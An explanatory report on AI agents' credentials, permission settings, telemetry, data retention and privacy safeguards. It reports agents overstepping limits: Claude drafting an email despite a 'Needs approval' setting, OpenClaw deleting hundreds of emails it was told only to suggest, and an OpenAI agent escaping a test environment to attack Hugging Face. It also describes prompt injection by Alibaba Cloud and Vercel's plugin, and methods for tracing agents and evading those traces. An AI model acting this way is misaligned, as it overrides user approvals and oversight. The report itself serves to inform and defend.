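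A company ran these few checks on its own product, without an independent tester. The researchers did not test redirects, in which a server tells the software to send its request elsewhere, or try to capture a token during renewal. They also did not verify how Corvic encrypts stored credentials or whether it deletes them on request.

The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale that runs to 25. The rating for a pasted secret fell from 25 to 4, but prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These are the researchers' own judgements, but they had little reason to understate their product's benefits. The vault helps less with these last two threats because an agent that never sees the stored key can still issue real refunds if the key permits them. A key that works only on the payment company's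 test server removes that danger, with or without a vault.

The company that runs the vault holds a working credential until the customer removes it or the issuing service stops accepting it. Switching off the connector ends the agent's access without affecting other software that uses the same key. But the vault also puts many customers' credentials in one place. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets it stored for apps on its site, and told the affected users to replace them.

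Calling a feature a vault does not mean it hides passwords from the model. Instinct stores users' passwords for other services in a section called Vault. The company promises to use them only to provide the service and never to train its models, but this does not rule out the model seeing a password when it fills in a login form.

### Asking the user, or letting a model decide

A credential determines what an agent can do, and most agents also have permission settings that determine whether they must ask first. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems, 20 from papers and one an open-source project. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. These agents mostly either interrupted users often or gave them little say.

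ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action on a connected account, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. In the simulated bug fix, an agent with that rule would interrupt the developer eight times. People who face too many prompts tend to approve more than they should, according to earlier research that Michael and Roesner cite, so a prompt for every action may protect the developer less than a few well-chosen ones.

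ChatGPT's agent mode works in a browser on a remote machine, where the researchers found no permission settings. For example, the agent opened Gmail without prompting the user for permission.

Between these extremes, a second model can review each action and decide whether the user needs to see it. Codex has such a reviewer, which is off by default. When turned on, it applies to every tool in the session, and the user can't exempt the sensitive ones. The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Needs approval". With that setting selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action needed no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

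A draft does little harm, and someone who asks for one probably wants it. Still, a user who relies on that setting gets no warning that a model may answer in her place, and she could prevent this only by blocking the tool. The researchers could not inspect the code of any of the five products, and the companies may have changed the products since.

Each proposed system would only partly improve on this. Michael and Roesner checked whether the 21 systems required little work from the user, stated rules in a precise formal language, and enforced them with ordinary software, which gives the same answer each time. None did all three. The systems that require the least work often let the user write rules in everyday language or have a model guess them, and guessed rules are harder to check than formal ones.

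Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a system can guess users' permission choices. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant, and excluded two for invalid answers. Each participant decided 20 times whether to share data such as an address or passport details, choosing "always", "yes this time", "not this time" or "never". In five of the 20 questions, the assistant requested some data it did not need for the task.

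The researchers used these answers to build a model that predicts a person's choices from her earlier ones and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall. With no history of the person's decisions it was right 66.9% of the time, and one to four earlier requests added 10.8 points. When the researchers counted only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but this left some decisions unmade, which an assistant could put to the user.

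At 85.1% accuracy, the model would get about three of every 20 decisions wrong. A larger problem is that the researchers measured agreement with people's choices, which were often poor. Only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and people who believed that an unnecessary item was needed shared it 78% of the time. A perfect predictor would repeat these mistakes faster than the person could make them. People became more careful once they saw the assistant ask for things it didn't need, and the share who chose "never" at least once rose from 68% to 79%. They would lose the chance to notice such requests if the assistant decided silently. The study also used imagined scenarios, and people may decide differently about their own passports.

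The harm from a wrong guess depends on the action. If a model wrongly lets an agent read a test file, the developer loses little. Kenney and colleagues would require a person to approve money transfers, deletions, publication outside the company and changes to live systems. For the payment test, a reviewer model could approve the file reads and test runs, and the developer would decide whether to push the code. She would also need a visible list of what the reviewer approved, which she could not count on with Claude's "Needs approval".

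An instruction typed into the chat is weaker than any of these settings. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue said her inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the conversation, and her instruction was lost. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. A Gmail token without permission to delete would have prevented the deletions.

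### Access after the user says stop

An assistant can keep its access even when the user wants to end it. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for permission to read or delete files in a folder, and users could not withdraw that permission after granting it. New sessions started without it, but old sessions reopened from the app's history still had it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end the access only through the operating system's own controls, where they exist, or by uninstalling the app. Of the 21 proposed systems, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed this only between sessions.

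Instinct's users could disconnect their accounts, but the company kept the data it had already collected. Claire Vo, an early tester, disconnected the assistant from her Google account in August 2026, and hours later it sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked how, the bot replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports. A chatbot's description of how it works is weak evidence, but this one matches the company's terms, which allow Instinct to keep using data it has already indexed after a user disconnects a service, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*. Neither source shows that Instinct fetched new mail after Vo disconnected it.

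Google can block Instinct's future requests for mail, but it can't delete the copies on Instinct's servers. Another tester, Peter Yang, said the assistant would not delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool, after public complaints. By default, the company may also train its models on much of what it collects, and OKdiario notes that opting out takes effect only from that moment on. A user who wants Instinct out of her mail has to disconnect it and then separately ask the company to delete what it has stored.

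## What is recorded and who receives it

An AI assistant produces four streams of data. The model provider receives the content of each request to answer it, and keeps logs for billing and detecting abuse. The app vendor may collect product analytics, which show how people use the app and where it fails. Plugins, which are add-ons that other companies or individuals write, can send data to their makers.

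Suppose the developer's app relays her requests through the vendor's servers, her employer pays for the model, and she has installed one plugin. Once the agent has fixed the payment test, each party could hold the following:

| Party | Content | Data about her use |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The system prompt, her request, the files the agent read, its commands and the test results | Account, time, model, token count and the results of safety screening |
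| App vendor | The same content, if it keeps what it relays | Features used, errors and a device identifier, often with her account name |
| Plugin's maker | Whatever the plugin can read, which may include commands and files | Device identifier and details of the tools on her machine |
| Employer | The same content as the provider, if requests pass through a company gateway | Cost and model use for each employee |

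These are upper limits. A provider may delete the content once it has answered, and a vendor may keep nothing but a token count.

### What a telemetry switch controls

An app's telemetry switch usually covers only the vendor's analytics. The app still sends the content of each request to the model provider, because the model needs it to answer. The provider logs requests on its own computers after they arrive, so a setting in the app doesn't affect those logs. Plugins are separate programs with their own settings.

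Zed describes these streams separately for its code editor. The editor's analytics cover the features people use, the number of files in a project and the frameworks it detects, but no code. Users can open a log of what the editor has reported. Each event carries a random identifier, which Zed may link to a user's email address once she signs in. When she uses models that Zed hosts, Zed's servers also count her tokens for billing and rate limits. Zed stores her prompts only if she shares feedback or agrees to supply training data for its edit predictions.

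Claude Code has more opt-out settings. Besides model requests, Anthropic documents five connections: usage metrics (which contain no code or file paths), error reports, feedback reports, satisfaction surveys and a safety check on websites. Setting the variable `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops the metrics and surveys. Error reports still go to Sentry, an error-tracking company, unless the developer sets a second variable. A broader variable stops all five connections except the website check.

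Before Claude Code's web tool opens a page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of unsafe sites. This happens even when the model runs in the employer's account with Amazon or Google, where metrics and error reports are normally off. Anthropic can therefore learn which sites an agent visits even when it doesn't receive the prompts. An employer can turn the check off, but the agent then opens pages without checking them against the list.

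After a user rates a session in a survey, Claude Code may ask to share the transcript with Anthropic, a much larger upload than the rating. If the user agrees, the program removes recognisable keys, leaves source code intact and uploads the conversation. Anthropic says it won't train its models on transcripts shared this way, but if the user sends the same conversation with the `/feedback` command, Anthropic may use it to improve its products.

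GitHub's command-line tool, which an agent might run to submit the payment fix, also sends usage data unless the user opts out. But GitHub (2026) provides a mode that prints this data instead of sending it. The printout covers only the command the user has just run, so she would have to repeat the check for other commands.

### Four uploads in DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek Harness is a coding agent from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which launched it in August 2026. It had 1.54 million daily users on 4 November, by the company's count in Global Times' *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*. DeepSeek publishes the program's code, which in November made four kinds of upload by default:

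- **Session log:** the user's working folder, prompts, tool calls and their results, failed attempts and feedback notes
- **Plugin list:** the name and version of every active plugin, including private ones
- **Desktop analytics:** a device identifier, the user's DeepSeek account identifier, and facts about her computer
- **Feedback upload:** the session so far, each time she rates a message

DeepSeek's user guide says that setting the variable `DSH_TELEMETRY_MODE` to `DISABLED` turns usage telemetry off "entirely". However, the variable controls only the Harness plugin that uploads feedback. A different plugin attaches the session log to each model request. DeepSeek's command-line reference notes that the telemetry settings don't affect this plugin, but the project's introductory page and safety document don't mention the session log upload.

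A code change on 14 September 2026 turned the session log on by default. DeepSeek's *Data Processing Statement* (2026), as it stood in August, promised that Harness kept conversations, tool results and file paths on the user's device and did not upload them without consent. The new default broke that promise, unless failing to find a setting counts as consent. An update could have started the uploads for people who installed Harness while the promise was still accurate.

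In the desktop and web versions, a user can switch off "Upload Session Log" in the general settings. In the command-line version, the user has to edit a configuration profile. No version has an on-screen switch for the plugin list or the desktop analytics. When the session log setting is switched back on, Harness uploads the events it recorded while the setting was off. If the developer turned it off while she worked on the payment test and back on the next day, Harness would upload the events from that work.

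Later versions kept the default. *DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher known as ScarletKc read the code of version 0.2.2-rc.5, watched its network traffic and found that the plugin still sent file contents and command results. The plugin can attach up to 8 MiB to each request, enough for more than eight million characters of plain text.

The theft in Faisal's title is weaker evidence against DeepSeek. A user who posts as Lee lost cryptocurrency worth nearly $1 million, by Lee's estimate, and suspected Harness because it had processed a file containing a wallet's private key. Nobody has shown that the key left through the session log or that a thief got it from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had not commented by 3 December. Turning the log off might not have kept the key from DeepSeek, because whatever an agent reads goes into the next prompt. For people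 who use DeepSeek's own models, the session log mostly adds a second copy of what the prompts already sent, along with failed attempts and other material that the model no longer needs.

ZCode, a coding assistant from Z.ai, another Chinese AI company, went further. In September 2026 developers noticed that it was uploading files from their machines. Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* reports that one developer found ZCode had packed 313 megabytes of his files into an encrypted archive and tried 564 times to send it to cloud storage. Those attempts failed, but a 15-kilobyte file got through. ZCode had no setting to turn the uploads off. Z.ai apologised and said it had fixed the problem and destroyed the data. It also promised to publish ZCode's code and invite outside reviewers. Publication would help because users could look up ZCode's defaults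 in its code, as anyone can with Harness, instead of having to notice the uploads themselves.

### Plugins that collect data through the agent

Vercel, which hosts websites and web apps, makes a plugin for Claude Code. A developer who had installed it was working on a project unrelated to Vercel when Claude asked whether he would share his prompts and mentioned that Vercel was already collecting "anonymous usage data". TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'* reports what he found when he read the plugin's code.

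At the start of each session, the plugin sent Vercel a device identifier, the operating system, the frameworks it detected and the versions of installed command-line tools. It also sent the full text of every shell command that Claude Code ran. It needed the user's agreement only to send prompts. Vercel would therefore have received the command that starts the payment test, including the payment company's key if the model had put it there, even if the developer had refused to share her prompts.

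The plugin asked for consent through Claude instead of showing its own window. It added instructions to Claude's context for the model to ask the question and then run a shell command that depended on the answer. The question looked the same on screen as one from Claude Code itself, so a user could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was asking. She had no way to tell which company would receive her prompts.

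Vercel could easily have limited collection to relevant projects, because the plugin already contained code that checked which frameworks a project used. Users could opt out through an environment variable or configuration file, which Vercel described inside the plugin's own folder but did not mention during installation. Vercel had not replied to TechRadar's questions when the article appeared.

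In December 2026 a developer found Alibaba Cloud using a model in a similar way. He had frequently used the company's official command-line tool to query his servers, databases and bills. Alibaba Cloud's server blocked some of the requests and sent back about 7,000 bytes of text asking an AI agent to collect his username, email address and public internet address, along with the agent's system instructions, goals and list of tools, and submit them to a given address. He did not comply. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, he ruled out a program on his own machine as the source because the reply came with a valid Alibaba certificate and depended on the exact name and version the tool reported.

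Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its security system had sent the text after detecting frequent automated calls. The company said it wanted to recognise attacks more accurately, and promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts. Its reason was better than Vercel's, but it used the same technique as prompt injection attacks. An agent that learned to obey such messages from Alibaba would also be easier for a thief to fool.

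### The hidden marker in Claude Code

A vendor can also hide data in the content the model needs. On 30 June 2026, the Reddit user LegitMichel777 disclosed that Claude Code had been doing this since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes how it worked.

The check ran only if the user had set Claude Code to send its requests through a proxy, a server other than Anthropic's own. Claude Code then checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, and whether the proxy's address contained a Chinese domain or the name of a Chinese AI lab. It recorded the result in the system prompt by changing the date format and replacing the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with a near-identical character. A person reading the prompt would not notice the changes, but Anthropic's computers could detect them. The program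 stored the relevant text in scrambled form, so a simple search of the code would not have found it, and the release notes did not mention the check.

Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar described the marker as an experiment from March to prevent "account abuse from unauthorized resellers" and to protect against distillation. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, and it had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba of using Claude's output without permission. An unauthorised reseller typically gives customers the address of its own server, which forwards their requests through accounts the reseller controls. Anthropic would see only those accounts, but a marker inside the prompt would still reach it unless the reseller rewrote the text.

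The marker revealed little, far less than a session log. But the developer could not have stopped it by turning off telemetry or blocking Anthropic's analytics servers, because it travelled in the prompt. It could also mark the wrong people. An employee in Shanghai using a foreign company's gateway would have matched the same time-zone check as a reseller's customer. LegitMichel777 argued that skilled attackers could easily bypass the check, which suggests that it mostly caught people who weren't trying to hide. He also called it a "fundamental violation of user trust", since Claude Code can read files and run commands on the user's machine.

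Shihipar replied that the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker for some time. He promised that the next day's release would remove it. Anthropic could have disclosed the check in its terms without explaining the exact signal, and would have lost little if the stronger protections already worked.

### Tracing a harmful agent through the provider's logs

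Providers also look for more serious abuse than reselling. In 2025 a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that providers' logs can help identify who is behind a harmful agent. The victim can see only what the agent does, while the provider can see only its model calls and the account they belong to.

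In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own evaluation. Neither could identify the agent's owner until the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues propose making this connection faster with a canary, a distinctive signal that someone plants to find later.

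Suppose a stranger's price-monitoring agent floods the online shop with requests. The shop reports it to an authority, such as the police or a web platform's abuse team. The authority puts a made-up product code on a page that the agent will visit and notes when the agent reads it. The agent's harness passes the page to the model, so the code appears in the provider's logs. The authority sends the code and a short time window to the likely providers, and each searches the sessions active in that window. The provider whose logs contain the code can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or hand over details if the law requires it.

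This worked almost perfectly for owners who weren't trying to hide. The researchers recovered every reference code they planted in conversations, and every random identifier in the hacking exercises they used as another test. Ordinary web page processing sometimes removed a code before it reached the model, so the authority has to place the code in text that an agent is likely to keep.

An owner who wants to avoid detection can have another program rewrite all incoming text, which destroys exact codes. The researchers therefore use signals in the meaning or style of the text, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Each of these properties also appears in many innocent sessions, so the authority secretly picks a combination, for example five from a list of 30. The provider reports every session in which a trained classifier detects enough of the chosen properties.

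| Test with five planted properties | Needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

General rephrasing barely affected the results for web pages, but targeted rewriting by an owner who knew the full list of possible properties hid most of the marked conversations. Planting more properties makes the conversations harder to hide. With nine in each conversation, the provider still found 84.7% after targeted rewriting, which also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages. An agent that loses that much input will probably do its job worse.

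The false matches matter more for other customers. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would return about 150 unmarked conversations along with the marked one. A stricter rule, requiring six of the nine properties to match, would reduce the false matches to about 20 but miss a fifth of the marked conversations. The protocol therefore produces a list for people to investigate, and a provider that suspended every account on it would mostly punish the wrong customers.

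The tests also leave doubt about how well the method would work in practice. The researchers used conversations written by a small language model rather than any provider's real logs. The marked examples for web pages and hacking exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method also requires that the authority can reach the agent, and that an honest provider records each request and answer with its time and account and keeps these records long enough to search. If the agent's owner runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider has such a log.

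That log is the main privacy problem. The provider has to keep enough of what customers wrote to classify it, including the writing of the great majority who have done nothing wrong. The method can't find customers whose provider deletes everything after answering, so it gives authorities a reason to oppose such deletion. A classifier that finds conversations by mood or topic could also be used to find people for other purposes. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties, keep an audit record, have staff review matches before acting, and keep unrelated conversations inside the provider. These safeguards depend on the provider's honesty, which the protocol assumes.

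### When safety checks expose private data

An experiment that ended in November 2026 showed how a provider's security system can expose users' data. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, sent AI services nearly two million requests containing secret web links and test logins. He used each link and login only once, so any later attempt to use one would show which request it came from. Links that reached MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, were opened two to three days later from an internet connection in Singapore, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. This did not happen when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines.

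MiniMax responded that its security system had collected links from messages that arrived through other service providers and had opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had since stopped and deleted the stored addresses, and it denied keeping whole conversations. But anyone who has a private link can often open the page. If the developer had pasted a private link to the shop's refund rules into her prompt, MiniMax's system could have opened the document without her knowledge.

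MiniMax's statement also did not mention that one link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, weeks after Moore sent it, or that devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. MiniMax found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that conversations had reached third parties.

Privacy settings made little difference. A Chinese lab's systems requested the planted links after more than half of the prompts that Moore sent to its models between July and October, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. They did so after about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Moore later identified the lab as MiniMax. Some customers may not have known MiniMax was involved, because they had bought access through another company. Atlas Cloud, a US reseller, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers'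 data out of China. It stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

Moore also found signs that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host models. The attackers reused hundreds of his test keys for Amazon's cloud, some within hours. Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model. Even a company that keeps no logs can leak a prompt if an attacker copies requests as they arrive.

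### Training on users' data

A provider may also train future models on the content it receives. Each company decides this by account type, separately from its telemetry settings. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's chatbot collect data for training by default, according to Kaspersky's privacy guide *DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's chatbot lets users opt out, as most other chatbots do, according to DeleteMe, which sells a data-removal service. Business accounts and API keys usually have stricter rules.

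| Assistant | Personal accounts | API access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Trains by default | OpenAI commits not to train |
| Claude | Trains if the user's setting allows it | Anthropic does not train unless the customer opts in |
| DeepSeek | Trains by default, with an opt-out | The terms contain no commitment |

*Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a May 2026 review by the blogger cncsmonster, found that DeepSeek's API terms neither promise not to train on API data nor offer an opt-out. DeepSeek Harness sends its work through that API, so a company using Harness for its shop's code would have had no contractual assurance against training, even with all four uploads turned off. DeepSeek's privacy policy allows DeepSeek to train its models on personal data.

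The rules that apply to Claude Code depend on the account the user signs in with. If a contractor fixes the payment test through a personal Claude subscription with the training setting on, Anthropic may train on the shop's code that the agent reads. If he signs in with the shop's API key instead, Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit this training by default, but the shop's owner may never learn which login he used.

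## Ways to reduce what vendors and providers hold

The developer can reduce what other companies hold about her payment fix by sending them less or by limiting what they can keep or read. Each measure protects her from different parties.

| Measure | What it removes | From whom | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending less context | Files and notes the task doesn't need | Vendor and provider | Everything the model does need |
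| Redaction on the device | The personal details the filter recognises | Vendor and provider | Details it misses, and clues in the remaining text |
| Company gateway | The link to an employee's own account | Provider | The content, which the employer can now read too |
| Zero data retention | Stored prompts and answers | Provider | Flagged content and data from excluded features |
| Trusted hardware | Readable text during processing | Cloud company and provider's staff | The size and timing of requests, and calls to outside tools |
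| Local model | The request itself | Provider | App telemetry, plugins and calls to outside tools |

### Sending less context

File reads made up about a third of the context in Anthropic's simulated bug fix. If the developer names the failing test and the file that calculates refunds, the agent may skip its search and read fewer files. She can also switch off connectors she isn't using and start a new conversation instead of continuing an old one. Blocking the agent from folders such as exported customer orders protects more than careful prompt wording does, because the agent may otherwise open them on its own. Using invented customers in the test keeps real ones out of its output.

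Users can take these steps without anyone's permission, and the steps keep data from every company along the route. But the agent can't fix the refund code without reading it, and that may be the code the shop most wants to keep private.

Cutting context doesn't always make an agent's work worse. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. The agent replaced older tool results, such as files it had read many steps earlier, with a short placeholder, which halved the cost compared with keeping everything. With the model Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 54.8% of the problems with placeholders and 53.8% without them. The difference is too small to show that trimming helps, but the agent clearly didn't need most of the old material.

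Trimming does less for privacy than for token use, because the provider has already received each file by the time the harness drops it. It mainly protects her when the conversation later moves to another provider, which then receives only the shortened history. To keep a file from the first provider, she has to stop the agent from reading it.

### Removing personal data on the device

Redaction means finding personal details in a text and removing or replacing them. Suppose the payment test prints a customer's name and email address, a refund of $49.99 and an expected refund of $50.00. A program on the developer's laptop could replace the name with "CUSTOMER_1" and the address with "EMAIL_1" before sending the request, then put the originals back into the answer. The model could still find the one-cent rounding error. If the program also redacted the amounts as private financial data, it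 would hide the error the model has to fix.

A program that redacts prompts has to run before the request reaches anyone else. If a vendor redacts prompts on its own server, the model provider doesn't receive the removed text, but the vendor has already received the original.

Simple filters search for fixed patterns, which works for email addresses and many API keys. Claude Code runs such a filter on the transcripts that users agree to share as feedback, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. Names are harder, because the same name may belong to a customer or a historical figure. OpenAI (2025) trained a model called Privacy Filter to make such distinctions, for example between a famous scientist's biography and a private person's contact details. OpenAI reported record precision, the share of flagged items that are personal. For privacy, the share of personal items that the filter misses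 matters more, and it can be high even when precision is high.

In *PAPILLON* (Li Siyan and colleagues, 2025), a small model on the user's side rewrote each request to leave out personal details, sent the rewritten request to a stronger remote model, and used the reply to write the final answer. The best version of this system kept the quality of the answer in about 85% of cases but still let about 7.5% of the personal details through.

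An agent is harder to protect than those chat requests. It reads many files and command results without the user there to check each one, so the filter has more chances to miss something. The text left after filtering can also identify people. If the shop's order numbers stay in the test output, anyone with access to its order database can look up the customer.

### A gateway run by the company

A company can require its staff's requests to pass through its own gateway before they reach the provider. The gateway attaches the company's credential, so the provider sees one company account instead of each developer's own. It can also apply the same redaction rules to every request and block models whose data terms the company doesn't accept. The company can then enforce rules that a developer might forget while hurrying to fix a payment test.

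The provider still receives the content that the gateway lets through, and that content may identify the user. Harnesses often describe the user's machine in the prompt, and a folder path may contain her name. To hide her identity, the gateway would have to rewrite the text as well as change the credential.

The gateway also gives the employer a readable copy of everything she sends. A company that wants to reduce the data held about its employees' use has to limit its own logs, for example by recording token counts without prompts. Otherwise it moves the collection from the provider to itself and creates a single store that would attract thieves. Anthropic also offers employers a separate service, the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of the Claude Code sessions it covers are stored for six years by default, but it doesn't capture sessions under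 zero data retention.

A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it, and traffic from plugins and the vendor's analytics usually does not. A developer could also bypass the gateway by signing in with a personal account. Anthropic lets employers restrict Claude Code logins to their own organisation, which prevents this on machines they manage.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

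Without a zero data retention arrangement, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and answers.

The developer can't turn on zero data retention herself. OpenAI and Anthropic approve customers individually, and Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Any arrangement her employer has doesn't cover her session if she signs in to Claude Code with her own subscription.

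The arrangement also depends on which features she uses. When Claude Code runs the payment test on her laptop, the commands and file edits happen there, and the provider handles only the messages to and from the model. But some features can't work without storage, and Anthropic's arrangement leaves these out:

- **Code execution:** programs that run on Anthropic's machines, where data can stay for up to 30 days
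- **Batch processing:** jobs that Anthropic runs later at its own pace, with storage for 29 days
- **Uploaded files:** storage until the customer deletes them or they expire
- **Managed agents:** transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts, stored until the customer deletes them

Under Anthropic's original arrangement, its server generally accepts requests that use these features and applies its ordinary retention rules to the data, so a developer who sends the refund code to a hosted container could lose the protection without noticing. A customer with Anthropic's healthcare settings gets an error message instead. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool are also outside the original arrangement by default because they use code execution to filter results.

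OpenAI excludes similar features, including file storage, batch jobs and hosted agents. Even for eligible requests, it may keep encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours to process the same text faster next time. If the model calls a tool on another company's server, that company's retention policy applies.

Both providers also keep some content that their automated systems flag. Anthropic may retain a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them.

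#### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5

The strongest models can have stricter retention rules. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require 30 days of retention by default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says Opus 5 is compatible with zero data retention. A shop with a zero-retention arrangement could use Opus 5 for the payment fix, but could use Fable 5 only if Anthropic made an exception or the shop accepted retention for one workspace.

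The retention rule still applies to a user who brings her own API key, as a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* explains. It also applies to customers who use the model through Amazon. If the model needs retention that the customer hasn't allowed, AWS blocks the request and returns an error, so the customer at least learns of the requirement.

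Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the retention rule exists because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, become visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each access.

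Anthropic expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers complained on social media, and many regulated firms found the models difficult to use. As a stopgap, Anthropic let eligible organisations use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications.

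In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a lasting alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Prompts and answers are still kept for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud storage and under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans them for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details and decides how to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversation, Jon Turow, who leads its safeguards for frontier models, told Metz. The record of each case contains neither prompts nor answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

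Anthropic calls this a form of zero data retention, but the name describes only what Anthropic keeps. The shop now has to secure a month of its own prompts, pay for the storage and control which employees can read them. Having that record lets it investigate an agent that misbehaves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that banks wanted this because many of them work under rules about who may see certain information, and their own staff already have the necessary clearance.

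OpenAI chose a similar design without first withdrawing zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. However, customers can't be certain of keeping zero data retention, because OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for particular customers after written notice. In some of those cases, its staff could read content that its classifiers flag.

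#### The order to keep deleted chats

A provider's promise to delete data is also subject to court orders. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but in May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order applied even to chats deleted by people with no connection to the lawsuit.

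The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. If the developer had pasted her refund code into a personal ChatGPT account that June and deleted the chat the next day, OpenAI would still have had a copy. OpenAI would have had no stored copy to preserve if she had sent the code through an API account with zero data retention.

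OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. In October 2025 the court ended the general obligation, with effect from 26 September, and OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. The publishers also obtained an order for a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* uses that demand to argue for systems whose operators can't read the conversations.

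### Trusted hardware and attestation

A server normally has to decrypt a request to run the model on it. Confidential computing keeps the data readable only inside a protected area of the processor and its memory, which the owner of the machine can't inspect through the operating system. Through attestation, the hardware signs a report that gives the user evidence that the remote machine works this way.

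Omega, which Bodea and colleagues designed in December 2025 to run agents in the cloud, shows how this works. If the developer's agent ran there, her app would go through these steps before it sent any code:

1. Before the protected machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the first program it will run. Changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint.
2. That program loads the rest of the system, takes a fingerprint of each part and compares it with an expected value. It stops if they differ. The system also checks a signed report from the graphics processor that will run the model.
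3. The developer's app sends a random number.
4. The server creates a new encryption key. The processor signs a report that contains the first program's fingerprint, her random number, and fingerprints of the new key and of the graphics processor's report.
5. Her app checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the random number is hers, and that all the fingerprints match software she trusts. If a check fails, the app can stop there, before it has sent any code.
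6. Her app and the server use the new key to agree on a shared secret, which encrypts the request.

The random number prevents the cloud company from replaying an old report. Including the key in the signed report prevents a dishonest server from forwarding another machine's genuine report and then reading the request itself. After the task, Omega returns another signed report that covers the model, the agent's rules, the input and the result. To save time, it reuses the measurements of parts that haven't changed. The same evidence can help show which model answered.

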